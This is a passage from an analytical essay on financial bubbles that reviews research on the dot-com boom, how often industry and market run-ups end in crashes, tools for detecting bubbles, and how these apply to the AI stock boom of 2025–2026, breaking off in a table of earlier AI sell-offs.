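Doubt rose and fell over these years. Twice a year from 1989 to 1998, Shiller and two colleagues asked American institutional investors, among other things, whether they expected prices to rise only in the short run. Shiller (2000) reported in *Measuring Bubble Expectations and Investor Confidence* that the answers swung noticeably from one half-year to the next. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's timing model, by contrast, the number of investors who know about the overpricing only grows.

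### The cost of being early

Suppose one investor heard Greenspan's speech in 1996, sold everything and put $100 into short-term government bills. Another kept $100 in the Nasdaq. Leaving out the index's small dividends, their money would have grown roughly as follows:

| Date | Sold and held government bills | Stayed in the Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | $100 | $100 |
| March 2000 | $117 | $388 |
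| 21 September 2001 | $127 | $109 |
| October 2002 | $129 | $86 |

The seller was behind for nearly five years, and at the peak she had less than a third as much money as the investor who stayed in the market. A fund manager in her position would have had to explain the shortfall to clients every quarter.

Investors who held on after Greenspan's speech, the first famous warning, did not need good timing to do much better than those who sold. Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, notes that the Nasdaq last closed above 3,000 on 11 December 2000, nine months after the peak. An investor who sold that day would have had about $230 for every $100 held at the time of the speech.

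The sell-out rule from the timing model gives a similar answer. Between the speech and the peak, the Nasdaq grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 42% a year, about 37 percentage points more than cash. An investor who thought half the price was bubble should have held as long as she estimated the hazard rate at less than 0.37 ÷ 0.5, or 74% a year. Nobody knew in advance, though, that prices would rise so fast.

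Late buyers did far worse. A person who put $100 into the index when Greenspan repeated his doubts in January 2000 had $28 left at the low. Selling in time was also hard once the fall began, since the Nasdaq lost 9.67% on 14 April 2000 alone, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (2015). The index did not close above its old peak until April 2015, and by then some of the leading companies of 2000 had left the exchange. Dell's shares had sold for more than $50 in March 2000, but shareholders received just under $14 a share when the company went private in 2013, Fortune (2015) reported.

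Greenspan had spoken about share prices in general, and the broader market took much longer to return to its level on the day of his speech. The S&P 500 stood at 744 that day and was still at 777 at its low in October 2002. It returned to its earlier level only during a second crisis, closing at about 735 on 27 February 2009, more than twelve years after the speech (Calculated Risk, 2009, *Party Like It's ... 1996*).

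Campbell and Shiller's figures help explain why a correct view of value is a poor guide to timing. The ratio of dividends to prices explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes over the following year, while share prices relative to ten years' average profits explained 30% of the variation over the following decade. Even so, ten years after Shiller's warning of mid-1996, the S&P 500 was close to 50% higher after inflation, so his forecast was wrong even over the period it covered. Campbell and Shiller also applied the dividend ratio to prices at the start of 2000 and projected a 55% real loss over ten years. The index lost about 40%.

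### The growth that prices implied

By February 2000 internet companies made up 6% of the value of all American listed companies, and their shares had returned more than 1,000% in two years. Ofek and Richardson found in *DotCom Mania* that the shares had lost that entire gain by the end of the year. In a working-paper version, they calculated how fast the companies' profits needed to grow to justify the February prices.

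Most of the companies had no profits, so Ofek and Richardson calculated what each type of internet business would have earned with the same profit margin as its traditional counterpart. The 50 online retailers, for instance, had sales of $4.5 billion and losses of $3.6 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers, they would have made a profit of $85 million. Investors valued them at $72.7 billion, or 856 times that hypothetical profit. For the whole sector of about 400 companies, the ratio was 605.

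Suppose that the ratio would drop to 20 after ten years, which is high by historical standards, and that the companies paid no dividends in the meantime. Then

605 = 20 × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))¹⁰,

where g is the yearly growth of profits and r is the return that investors require. If investors had required no return at all, profits would still have had to grow by 40.6% a year. With a required return of 16%, which Ofek and Richardson considered more reasonable, profits had to grow by 63.1% a year, or about 133-fold over the decade. Among all American companies between 1951 and 1998, only the best 2% managed more than 31.3% a year for ten years.

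For a sector worth about $1.2 trillion, this means that profits would have had to reach around $270 billion, about half of what all American companies earned after tax in 2000. A few companies might have grown that fast, but investors were pricing the entire sector as if it would, even though new competitors could easily enter it.

Pastor and Veronesi argue that uncertainty raises a share's value, because a small chance of enormous profits can justify a price that the most likely forecast can't. This weakens the calculation a little, but it applies best to single companies, since it is much harder to imagine 400 competing companies all being among the most successful in history.

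### Hedge funds on the way up

Informed investors should have noticed prices this extreme. Brunnermeier and Nagel looked at what hedge funds did, because their managers are skilled, well paid for results and free to bet against shares. They took managers' names from lists published before 1998, so that the sample would include funds that later failed, and collected the quarterly filings of 53 managers from 1998 to 2000. They measured the bubble using the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in value in about two years.

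| Date | Share of hedge funds' stock holdings in these companies | Share of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

Hedge funds held more of the most expensive technology shares than an index fund would have. Their exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, and those shares almost doubled in price over the next five months.

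Filings leave out short positions, so the funds could have been betting against the shares they reported owning. Brunnermeier and Nagel tested this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. The two rose and fell together, as they would if the funds were exposed to the sector. Only the funds that specialised in short selling bet against it, and they did not start until after July 1999.

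The managers also seem to have timed their sales well. Technology companies peaked at different times: 207 in the last quarter of 1999, 285 in the first quarter of 2000 and 198 in the third. On average the funds owned 0.54% of a company's shares one quarter before its peak and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling afterwards. A fund that copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by 4.5% a quarter, or about 19% a year. Copying their other holdings would have beaten similar shares by almost nothing.

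These results fit the timing model better than they fit theories based only on the cost of short selling. High costs can explain why a manager doesn't bet against a share she thinks is overpriced, but not why she buys it. The model also predicts that arbitrageurs who have sold will buy back in if the bubble survives an attack. Hedge funds cut their technology holdings in early 1999, the market kept rising, and they then nearly doubled the sector's weight in their portfolios in a single quarter.

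The study cannot show what the managers believed. A manager who thought the whole sector was fairly priced, but was good at telling strong companies from weak ones, could have made the same trades and profits. The profits are also uncertain, because the study covers only twelve quarters. The margin of error around 4.5% runs from slightly below zero to almost 10%.

Five of the 53 managers also dominate the totals, holding about 60% of the group's shares at the start of 1998. One of the five, Soros's firm, tripled its technology weight in the same quarter that the average jumped. Together the 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of American shares, too little to have moved the market much. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work a clinical study rather than a formal test.

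### Who bought, and who sold in March 2000

Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, covered far more investors. They used filings from 688 hedge fund firms, as well as from banks, insurers, mutual funds and investment advisers. The filings covered an average of 517 computer-related Nasdaq companies. An index of these companies, excluding Microsoft, rose more than fivefold between January 1997 and March 2000.

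An investor's technology holdings can grow just because prices rise, so Griffin and colleagues separated price gains from purchases. Suppose a mutual fund starts a quarter with $100 million of technology shares, the shares rise 20%, and the fund ends the quarter with $150 million of them. Price rises account for $20 million of the $50 million increase. If new money from savers accounts for another $10 million, the manager chose to buy the remaining $20 million.

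By this measure, institutions made 63.6% of net purchases during the run-up. Individuals bought 17.0% directly and the other 19.4% through mutual funds. Institutions made only 31% of purchases outside technology, so their heavy buying was specific to the sector. Hedge funds had the largest share of their portfolios in technology, but they owned only 6.2% of the sector at the peak, and investment advisers and mutual funds put in more money.

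Griffin and colleagues found that institutions dominated the buying of the large technology companies that made up most of the sector's value, while individuals dominated the buying of the smallest. Ofek and Richardson found that institutions owned a median of 25.9% of an internet company's shares in March 2000, against 40.2% for other companies. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Ofek and Richardson studied young internet companies and measured who owned the shares, not who was adding to their holdings.

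Hedge funds in the wider sample cut their technology holdings in the first half of 1999 and bought aggressively in the second, the same failed attack that Brunnermeier and Nagel found. The two samples probably overlap, but the larger one makes it unlikely that Soros's firm alone produced the pattern.

Griffin and colleagues used daily Nasdaq records and sorted more than 500 brokerage firms by client type. Institutions' cumulative net buying peaked on 7 March 2000, two days before the technology index. By 27 March the index was down only 8.5%, but it lost another 31.6% in the following month. Between 8 March and the end of April, institutional clients sold shares equal to 0.87% of the sector's value. Individuals bought throughout, especially customers of discount brokers, which charge low fees and give no advice. Savers withdrew almost nothing from mutual funds in these weeks, so fund managers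 were not selling to meet withdrawals.

This sequence looks like the end of the bubble in the timing model, where informed investors start to sell, and the price barely reacts and then suddenly drops. As the model also predicts, the fall in value was much larger than the selling. Institutions sold roughly $10 billion on net, while the sector's value fell by around $350 billion.

But the records cannot prove that the selling caused the fall. Every share that institutions sold had a buyer, and bad news about technology companies could have both lowered prices and prompted professionals to sell. Griffin and colleagues checked for this by searching news reports on each company. Institutions traded in the same direction as prices even on days without company news, which is evidence that they were not only reacting faster to headlines. This check would miss news about interest rates or the whole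 sector. Other researchers put more weight on insiders becoming free to sell their shares.

The records also provide little evidence of what institutions knew, except in six unusual cases. These were subsidiaries, such as Palm, whose market price was plainly too high compared with that of the parent company. Institutions bought 1.5% of these companies' value between 60 and 12 trading days before the mispricing ended, then switched to selling. Six companies are too few to settle what institutions knew, but these are the only cases in the study where buyers could check the overpricing with simple arithmetic.

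Not all institutions left, either. Investment advisers bought heavily in the two quarters after the peak, and institutions as a group made 36% of net purchases in the following year, while the technology index fell 73%. Many of these professionals do not look like arbitrageurs who had noticed a bubble and were waiting to sell.

### The prices in hindsight

DeLong and Magin think that people date the start of the bubble much too early. They judge whether a past price was too high by what its buyers had earned by October 2005. On their strictest test, which counts a price as too high only if its buyers lost money after inflation, the Nasdaq was overpriced only from November 1998, sixteen months before the peak.

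They also say that someone who bought at the time of Greenspan's speech earned 8.1% a year after inflation, more than the long-run average of 6.5% for shares. This appears to be a mistake, because by their own account the index in 2005 was at about 40% of its peak, or a little over 2,000. A rise from 1,300 to that level is only about 3% a year after inflation, roughly what they expect from long-term bonds, so the shares were neither a disaster nor a bargain in December 1996.

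A later end date gives a similar picture. In August 2017 the Nasdaq stood at about 6,400. Discounting that level back at the return an investor might fairly want gives the price at which she would have earned exactly that return:

| Date | Actual Nasdaq | Price that would have earned 8% a year to 2017 | Price that would have earned 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 890 |
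| Spring 1999 | 2,500 | 1,560 | 1,120 |
| March 2000 | 5,049 | 1,670 | 1,210 |
| October 2002 | 1,114 | 2,030 | 1,550 |

The calculation ignores dividends, assumes the 2017 price was correct and doesn't account for other ways history could have gone. Even so, the hedge funds that sold in the spring of 1999 seem to have been right about value, because the index was at least 60% too high. It then doubled in less than a year. Greenspan's first warning is harder to judge, because that depends on whether a fair return for investors was 8% or 10%. The peak was three to four times too high at either rate.

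The table also suggests that prices fell too far. In *A Long-Run Performance Perspective on the Technology Bubble*, Franke and Löffler (2018) ask whether the peak prices were fair and only the fall was a mistake. Their best example is Amazon, which dropped from $66.75 in March 2000 to $5.91 in October 2001 and traded above $950 in August 2017. An investor who bought at the March 2000 price and held until then earned about 16% a year.

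Amazon is a survivor, so Franke and Löffler studied internet and technology shares in general from March 2000 onwards. They compared the shares' monthly returns with those of shares of similar risk. If the peak prices had been too high, the technology shares should have earned less. They found no conclusive evidence of this, and concluded that the companies' later cash flows and risk may not have warranted the fall in the early 2000s.

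But failing to find a shortfall is weak evidence against overpricing, because even paying far too much lowers annual returns only slightly over a long period. Paying twice what a share was worth in March 2000 would have reduced an investor's return by only about four percentage points a year through 2017. Technology shares' returns can easily differ from those of similar shares by 18 points in a typical year. Over 17 years, chance alone would then shift the average by about 18 ÷ √17, or 4.4 points a year, so a test of this kind could easily miss a peak price that was double what it should have been.

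Adjusting returns for risk can also hide a bubble. If researchers compare technology shares with other expensive, fast-growing companies that investors also overpaid for, both groups do badly and the gap between them looks small. Before any risk adjustment, the Nasdaq rose by 27% between its peak and August 2017, less than consumer prices did, while the S&P 500 rose by about 77%.

There is stronger evidence that prices fell too far than that they were fair at the peak. From its low in October 2002 to August 2017, the Nasdaq returned about 12% a year, compared with about 8% for the S&P 500, excluding dividends.

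## How long overpricing lasts, and whether its end can be forecast

The dot-com boom is famous because it ended in a crash, so it can't show how often steep price rises end that way. To find out, researchers have to collect every rise that fits a fixed definition, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were followed by a crash.

### Forty industries that doubled

In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), the economist Eugene Fama defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Under this definition, a price rise is a bubble only if somebody can forecast the fall from information available at the time. Fama thought nobody had managed this.

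In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You used American share returns from 1926 to 2014 to test whether crashes can be predicted. They sorted listed companies into 48 industries and counted a run-up when an industry's shares gained at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

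| Industries after a run-up | Number | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| Did not crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

Industries whose share prices had doubled had a crash rate of 53%, compared with 14% for an industry in an ordinary two-year period. Yet their average return and the whole market's were both about zero over the same two years. Greenwood and colleagues concede to Fama that a doubling alone does not predict that an industry will do worse than other shares. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

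"Bubbles for Fama" disputes Eugene Fama's broader claim that nothing about the future is predictable. The chance of a crash was 20% after an industry's stocks gained 50%, 53% after a gain of 100% and 80% after a gain of 150%, although only 15 run-ups were that large. The chance of another big gain did not rise to match. Run-ups also tended to come late in general rallies, so comparing these industries with the market makes their later returns look better. Over the two years after a run-up, they returned about 10 percentage points less than short-term government bills.

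Fama could reply that a high chance of a crash does not prove that a price is wrong, if gains in the industries that keep rising offset losses in those that fall. Greenwood and colleagues accept that investors may reasonably bid up a new industry until disappointing news arrives.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 21 crashes come from eight periods: 1928–29, 1936–37, 1961, 1968, 1972, 1979–80, 1999–2000 and 2007–08. Four of the crashes came from the 1929 boom, and most of the five in 1999–2000 came from the dot-com boom. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the exercise abroad and found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed. But the ordinary crash rate there was 24%, so a run-up raised the chance of a crash by less than in the original sample, and many countries shared the same booms.

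If the hazard rate is constant, a 53% chance of a crash within two years implies a rate of about 37% a year. Under the sell-out rule in Abreu and Brunnermeier's timing model, an arbitrageur who faces that rate and believes that half of the price is bubble should hold only while the price's growth exceeds the return on cash by more than about 19 percentage points a year.

### How long the crashes took to arrive

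In the 21 American industries that crashed, prices peaked six months after the run-up first qualified, on average, and rose another 30% in the meantime. The average hides a wide spread:

| Months from the signal to the peak | Industries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 5 to 9 | 6 |
| 11 to 17 | 6 |

The timing of the crash mattered a great deal to anyone betting on a fall. Where the crash began within three months, the shares lost an average of 41% in the first year, but in the other crash cases they gained 22%. Waiting for the fall to start before selling was also risky, because 17 of the 21 industries lost 20% or more in at least one month.

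Six months is also too short an estimate of how long overpricing lasts. The count starts only after an industry's share prices have doubled, and the rule leaves out any crash that took longer than two years. German technology shares, for example, qualified in March 1998, 23 months before they peaked.

Greenwood and colleagues list the returns for each industry, so we can count how often selling would have beaten holding. Suppose an investor sold each of the 40 industries as soon as it qualified and bought government bills. She would have been ahead in 19 cases after one year, or about half the time, and in 24 cases after two years, which is only a little better than chance.

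### Signs that raised the odds

Compared with other run-ups, those that crashed had usually become more volatile over the previous year, and more of their companies had issued new shares. Their youngest companies had risen the most, and the whole market was expensive relative to its profits. Most of the two-year gain in these run-ups had come in the second year.

Trading was heavy in nearly all the run-ups, so it did not distinguish those that crashed from those that didn't. Models of resale do predict that heavy trading accompanies bubbles. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups either, since sales grow fast in almost every industry whose stock prices double.

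Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven characteristics, so some could pass by luck. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one would be 43%. After the researchers corrected for this, six characteristics still passed in the American data and eight abroad. Even so, trading on them could hardly beat the market over one year. It did better over two years or more, especially for investors who moved into government bills, but the calculation benefits from hindsight about which characteristics had worked.

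*Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026) reports that Greenwood applied the signs to AI shares in January 2026. Greenwood found high prices and rising volatility in parts of the market but little acceleration. He called this "early bubble" and warned that the signs were not conclusive.

Share issuance has changed the most since then. Owen Lamont, who co-wrote the study of Palm and is now a portfolio manager, had argued in Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* that one ingredient of a bubble, a wave of new shares, was missing because companies were buying back their own. Fortune (2026) reported that he was sounding the alarm by June, just before SpaceX's huge listing. Anthropic's even larger listing followed in November.

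Semiconductor shares nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and had very probably met the definition of a run-up by then. Based on the historical record, the chance of a 40% fall within two years would be about even. By mid-November the main chip index was 27% below its October level, less than the 40% fall that counts as a crash.

### Booms in whole markets

Crashes look rarer in studies of national stock markets. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) collected 3,470 yearly returns from about 40 stock markets since 1900, including several that wars or revolutions closed. He examined how often a market that had doubled later lost at least half its value.

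| Starting point | At most half the price one year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 2% | 6% |
| After doubling in one year (72 cases) | 4% | 15% |
| After doubling in three years (460 cases) | 5% | 10% |

Only three of the 72 one-year doublings were followed by a halving the next year: Austria in 1924, Argentina in 1977 and Poland in 1994. Over five years, the market had doubled again in about 27% of the 72 cases. Goetzmann concludes that most booms do not end in a crash that wipes out the gains.

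Goetzmann's figures differ from Greenwood and colleagues' partly because they measure a fall differently. Suppose shares qualify as a boom at $100, rise to $130 and then drop 40% to $78. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash because they measure from the peak. Goetzmann does not, because he measures from $100 and $78 is more than half of that. His measure suits someone deciding whether to sell at the signal, while theirs captures what a late buyer might lose. Another reason for the gap is that Goetzmann studies national markets, which spread their risk over many industries.

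In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) found 394 overlapping three-year periods with gains of at least 50%. Within five years, 144 of these were followed by another 50% gain and 50 by a full reversal. Three-year doublings were rare and came from a handful of historical events. After them, full reversals outnumbered further doublings by ten to seven.

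Goetzmann and colleagues repeated Greenwood and colleagues' industry study on data from 1871 to 1938, which the original study had not used for its main results. Prices again stayed roughly flat on average after a boom. But a one-year doubling made both a crash and a second boom more likely, which Goetzmann and colleagues attribute to higher volatility. Greenwood and colleagues had found that a run-up raised the chance of a crash even when they compared equally volatile industries. It is therefore unsettled whether a boom makes a fall more likely than a further gain, or just makes both more likely.

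### Counting from the first warning

Histories of bubbles often measure the time between an early warning and the peak. For the dot-com boom, the answer was 39 months from Greenspan's first speech. Three other episodes give similar lags, with approximate price changes that leave out dividends, rents and inflation:

| Boom | Early warning | Months to the peak | Further rise | Lowest price after the peak, compared with the warning |
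|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares, 1920s | Roger Babson, September 1927 | 24 | 95% | −79% (1932) |
| Japanese shares, 1980s | George Soros, autumn 1987 | 26 | 50% | −73% (2009) |
| American houses, 2000s | Dean Baker, August 2002 | 47 | nearly 50% | slightly higher (2012) |

Babson, a business forecaster, repeated his prediction of a crash every September until it came true. Soros expected a crash to begin in Tokyo in 1987, but New York crashed instead and Japanese shares recovered within months. Baker, an economist in Washington, was right that there was a housing bubble, but average house prices never fell below their level when he first said so, except after adjusting for inflation.

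Such a table is a poor guide to new warnings because its compiler started from the crashes. Suppose a hundred booms each attract a famous warning and twenty of them crash. Anyone who looks back from the crashes finds twenty warnings, all correct. Someone hearing a new warning also needs to know about the other eighty, which the table leaves out and histories rarely cover.

Robert Shiller gave one of the forgotten warnings himself. Fortune (2013) reported that he had told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that he found the boom in American shares "most concerning". The S&P 500 was then at about 1,800. It fell briefly below that level in early 2014 but has stayed above it since, and by October 2026 it was more than four times as high. In 2008 the Australian economist Steve Keen forecast that house prices in his country would fall by 40%, and he lost a public bet on the forecast.

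The lag between warning and peak also depends on which warning is counted. Greenspan spoke of "froth" in American housing in May 2005, and counting from his remark instead of Baker's paper cuts the lag from 47 months to 14. For AI, the count might start with Hartnett's "baby bubble" remark of May 2023. If chip shares peaked in October 2026, which nobody can yet know, the lag was 41 months.

A better method is to collect the warnings before knowing which came true. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for talk of speculation (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). They found that the press constantly "cries wolf", but that a bubble was much more likely when such talk rose far above its usual level. Their index put the probability of a bubble at 94%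 before the dot-com crash and 97% for AI in September 2026. The 97% figure is the top of a range of estimates (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The models' training data also includes how the older booms ended, which could make the index look better on past cases than it would have been at the time.

Even if the 97% figure were correct, it would not show when prices will fall. Firstlinks' *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, a comment on newer research by Greenwood and Christian Stolborg, concludes that shares should not be expected to plunge soon even when they are certain to be in a bubble.

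### Valuation ratios

Forecasting the end of overpricing requires a tool that works over months, but Campbell and Shiller's ratios work over a decade. If shares cost twice their normal multiple of profits and that multiple returns to normal over ten years, the yearly return is about 7 percentage points lower. This drag is hard to see in a single year, when shares commonly finish 18 points above or below their average. Over ten years the ups and downs partly cancel, and the typical error in the average yearly return shrinks to 18 ÷ √10, or about 6 points, which is smaller than the drag.

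The ratios also give little reason to expect American shares as a whole to fall soon. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* reports that the S&P 500 cost 19.0 times expected profits in mid-October 2026, down from about 22 a year earlier. That is $5.26 of expected profit for each $100 invested, almost the same as the ten-year government bond paid. The ratio depends on analysts' profit forecasts, though.

### Tests for explosive prices

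A different tool ignores value and looks at the path of prices. In an ordinary market, the height of a price reveals little about its next move. In a bubble of the constant-risk kind, growth speeds up as the bubble takes over more of the price. The test looks for this with the equation

change in price = α + β × (previous price) + random noise,

where prices are usually in logarithms. If β is clearly above zero, the price grows faster the higher it gets, and statisticians call it explosive. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a version, known as PSY, that repeats the test over many start and end dates. It can therefore date the beginning and end of several explosive spells, and central banks use it to monitor markets.

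Three groups have applied such tests to the AI boom. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, used PSY on data from January 2017 to January 2025. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, applied PSY to monthly prices from 1975 to 2025, both unadjusted and after removing the part that technology might justify. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, built a test that allows for changing volatility, which can trigger false alarms in older versions.

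| Researchers | Nasdaq index during the AI boom | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Bubble from December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubbles in all the Magnificent Seven except Apple |
| Chen and colleagues | No explosive spell | Signals remain for Tesla and Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | No explosive spell | Continuing in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron in early 2026; Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024 |

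The results conflict even on Apple. An older test flagged 11 of the 12 companies Sarkar and Wells studied, while their own test flagged six, mostly chip makers.

Chen and colleagues explain that such a test can mislead because profits can grow faster and faster for a while as a new technology spreads, which makes even a reasonable price look explosive. In simulations without a bubble, the PSY test detected one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the measure, instead of the intended 5%. To correct for this, the researchers estimate how share prices related to technology investment, patents and productivity before the boom, then test the part of prices that this relationship doesn't explain.

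The correction can instead hide a bubble. If high share prices help companies pay for data centres, the bubble raises technology investment, which then appears to justify the prices. Chen and colleagues therefore say that finding no explosive growth after the correction limits how much there can be, but doesn't prove that nobody is speculating. Their data also end in December 2025, before chip shares doubled.

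These tests gave little help with timing in the dot-com boom. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the Nasdaq's bubble to April 1995, when the index was below 1,000. It never fell that low again, even in October 2002, so an investor who sold on that signal could never have bought back at a lower price. Chen and colleagues' version of PSY finds the main explosive spell only from November 1999, four months before the peak, and an investor who relied on it would have had to trust a barely significant result.

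An explosive spell can end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's to September 2024, but by their figures the shares were at $147 in November 2024, up from $18 in January 2023.

### Models that predict a date

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues went further and tried to forecast the date itself. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) reviews their model, which borrows from the physics of materials that crack under stress. In its usual form,

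log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ),

where t is today's date and T is the critical date, when the boom should end. The B term makes the price climb ever more steeply towards T. The C term adds waves that come faster as T approaches. With ω at about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before, so peaks might come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before the critical date. An analyst who sees the waves shortening can work out where they converge.

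The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so it can closely fit data that lack the shortening waves it is meant to detect. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested the method on simulated breakdowns of communication networks. When the waves were present, the model predicted the critical date to within a few steps from as far as 400 steps ahead. But it also explained more than 99% of the variation in ordinary accelerating curves that contained no such waves. A close fit to share prices is therefore weak evidence that the predicted date is meaningful.

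Sornette's forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2009 his group predicted that a bubble in Chinese shares would end later that month. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value within weeks. In 2002 he and a colleague forecast that American shares would keep falling until 2004, but they reached their lowest point that October and rose strongly in 2003.

Professional investors look for rougher signs that a market is peaking. In January 2026, GMO, an investment firm known for its warnings about bubbles, expected AI shares to eventually fall severely. But it saw none of the usual signs of a peak yet, such as the most speculative shares collapsing while the broad market still rises (GMO, 2026).

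### The cost of leaving early

An investor who is sure that an asset is overpriced, but has no reliable date for the fall, has to compare the cost of selling too early with the cost of selling too late. Suppose she sells a share for $100 and earns 4% a year on the cash, while the share doubles over two years. She then has $108.16, and the share must fall 46% from $200 before she is level with an investor who kept it. A 40% fall, which Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, would still leave her behind.

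| Yearly rise in the share after she sells | Fall needed if the rise lasts one year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 20% | 13% | 25% | 35% |
| 41% (doubles in two years) | 26% | 46% | 60% |

These figures look discouraging, but how far the price climbs has no effect on where she ends up if it eventually drops all the way back to fundamental value. What matters then is how overpriced the share was when she sold, and how long the bubble lasts. Fundamental value keeps growing in the meantime. If the company pays no dividends and investors require a return of 9% a year, its value grows at 9% while her cash grows at 4%. She comes out ahead only if the bubble ends within

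ln(price ÷ value when she sold) ÷ ln(1.09 ÷ 1.04) years.

| Price when she sold | The bubble must end within |
|---|---|
| 25% above value | 4.8 years |
| 50% above value | 8.6 years |
| 100% above value | 14.8 years |

An investor can be right about the overpricing and still lose by selling, if the business grows enough to justify its price before the bubble ends. The most extreme case in Goetzmann's history is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution whose share price doubled in 1602. Someone who sold in 1603 would have missed a 20-year boom and had to wait 80 years for the price to return to its old level.

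An investor who is confident that a share costs twice its value can therefore sell without knowing when the price will fall, provided she can wait many years and doesn't have to justify the delay to anyone. If the share is only 25% above its value, the price must fall within five years for selling to pay off, and estimates of value are rarely precise enough to detect such a small gap. Selling only half makes the result depend less on the date. Suppose a $100 holding doubles in two years and then loses 60%. An investor who kept it has $80, one who sold everything has $108 with interest, and one who sold half has $94. Without the crash, they have $200, $108 and $154.

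A short seller cannot wait in the same way, because her broker would demand more cash as the price doubled. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that even someone who has correctly identified a bubble needs "extremely deep pockets" and clients who can tolerate large swings to bet against it.

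## What turns doubt into a fall, and how to read the AI sell-offs

Prices can stay high for years while many professionals doubt them, so doubt alone is not enough to bring them down. Researchers have proposed four triggers. Doubters can learn from a public event that others are about to sell. Companies and their early owners can put more shares on the market than optimists will buy. Lenders can charge more, which hurts companies that need to borrow. Results can also disappoint the optimists. All four were present in the spring of 2000, and commentators named versions of all four in the autumn of 2026.

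### What ended the dot-com boom

Ofek and Richardson blame the fall in internet stocks on a surge in the number of shares that could be sold. When a company lists, its insiders usually agree not to sell for about six months, a period called a lock-up. Hundreds of internet companies had listed since 1998, so many lock-ups ended between late 1999 and the summer of 2000. By then, almost $300 billion of shares had become free to sell, about a quarter of the sector's value in February 2000. Ofek and Richardson compare a lock-up to a ban on short selling, because it stops people who may think the price is too high from selling.

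Their evidence about single companies is strong. Around the end of a lock-up, trading in a company's shares roughly doubled, and the shares fell 4% relative to other internet shares in five days. The number of insiders selling per company rose from fewer than one in a typical month to about four, and most of them were still selling half a year later. Before the crash, the shares trailed the internet index by as much as a third in the six months after a lock-up ended.

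The evidence from single companies is harder to extend to the whole sector. Comparing shares with the internet index helps explain which companies fell most, but not why the index itself dropped from 1,030 to 430 in March and April 2000. Insiders also sold only about 5% of the unlocked shares. Ofek and Richardson's figures add up to about $52 million per company in the seven months after the lock-up ended, or roughly $16 billion for the 305 companies they followed. All these figures leave out venture capital funds, which do not usually have to report their sales.

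Expiring lock-ups probably hurt many individual shares without ending the boom. From March 2000, shares did no worse after their lock-ups ended than before. Ofek and Richardson think the crash had already changed the optimists' minds by then, but if expiring lock-ups had driven the crash, one would expect the newly unlocked companies to have fallen further than the rest. Griffin and colleagues found little evidence that the end of lock-ups caused the reversal, either for the sector in March 2000 or around the peaks of individual companies, and report that Schultz (2008) found the same.

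Higher interest rates also fit the timing of the fall poorly. The Federal Reserve began raising rates on 30 June 1999, and the Nasdaq then rose another 88% before it peaked. Higher rates may still have had a slow effect, because most internet companies were losing money and depended on new funding. On 20 March 2000 the magazine *Barron's* listed companies that were running out of cash and calculated that 51 of 207 would do so within a year. The article publicised what anyone could have worked out from the companies' accounts, but the Nasdaq had already peaked ten days earlier.

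Other news that spring had little to do with the internet. On 14 March, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw data on the human genome. Biotechnology shares plunged, and the Nasdaq lost 4% that day. On 3 April it lost almost 8%, after settlement talks in the American government's case against Microsoft failed.

The theory that public events lead investors to sell together fits this sequence best, since professional investors began to leave in mid-March and no single piece of bad news was large enough to account for the fall. But the theory fits too easily, because if almost any news can bring sellers together, its supporters can always find some in the days before a crash.

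### Earlier AI sell-offs

Investors in AI shares went through three well-known falls in 2025:

| Sell-off | Size | Cause named at the time | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Nasdaq −3% and Nvidia −17% in one day | A cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Nasdaq in under three weeks, Nvidia in over four months |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | Nasdaq −24% | American tariffs | New record on 27 June, eleven weeks after the low |
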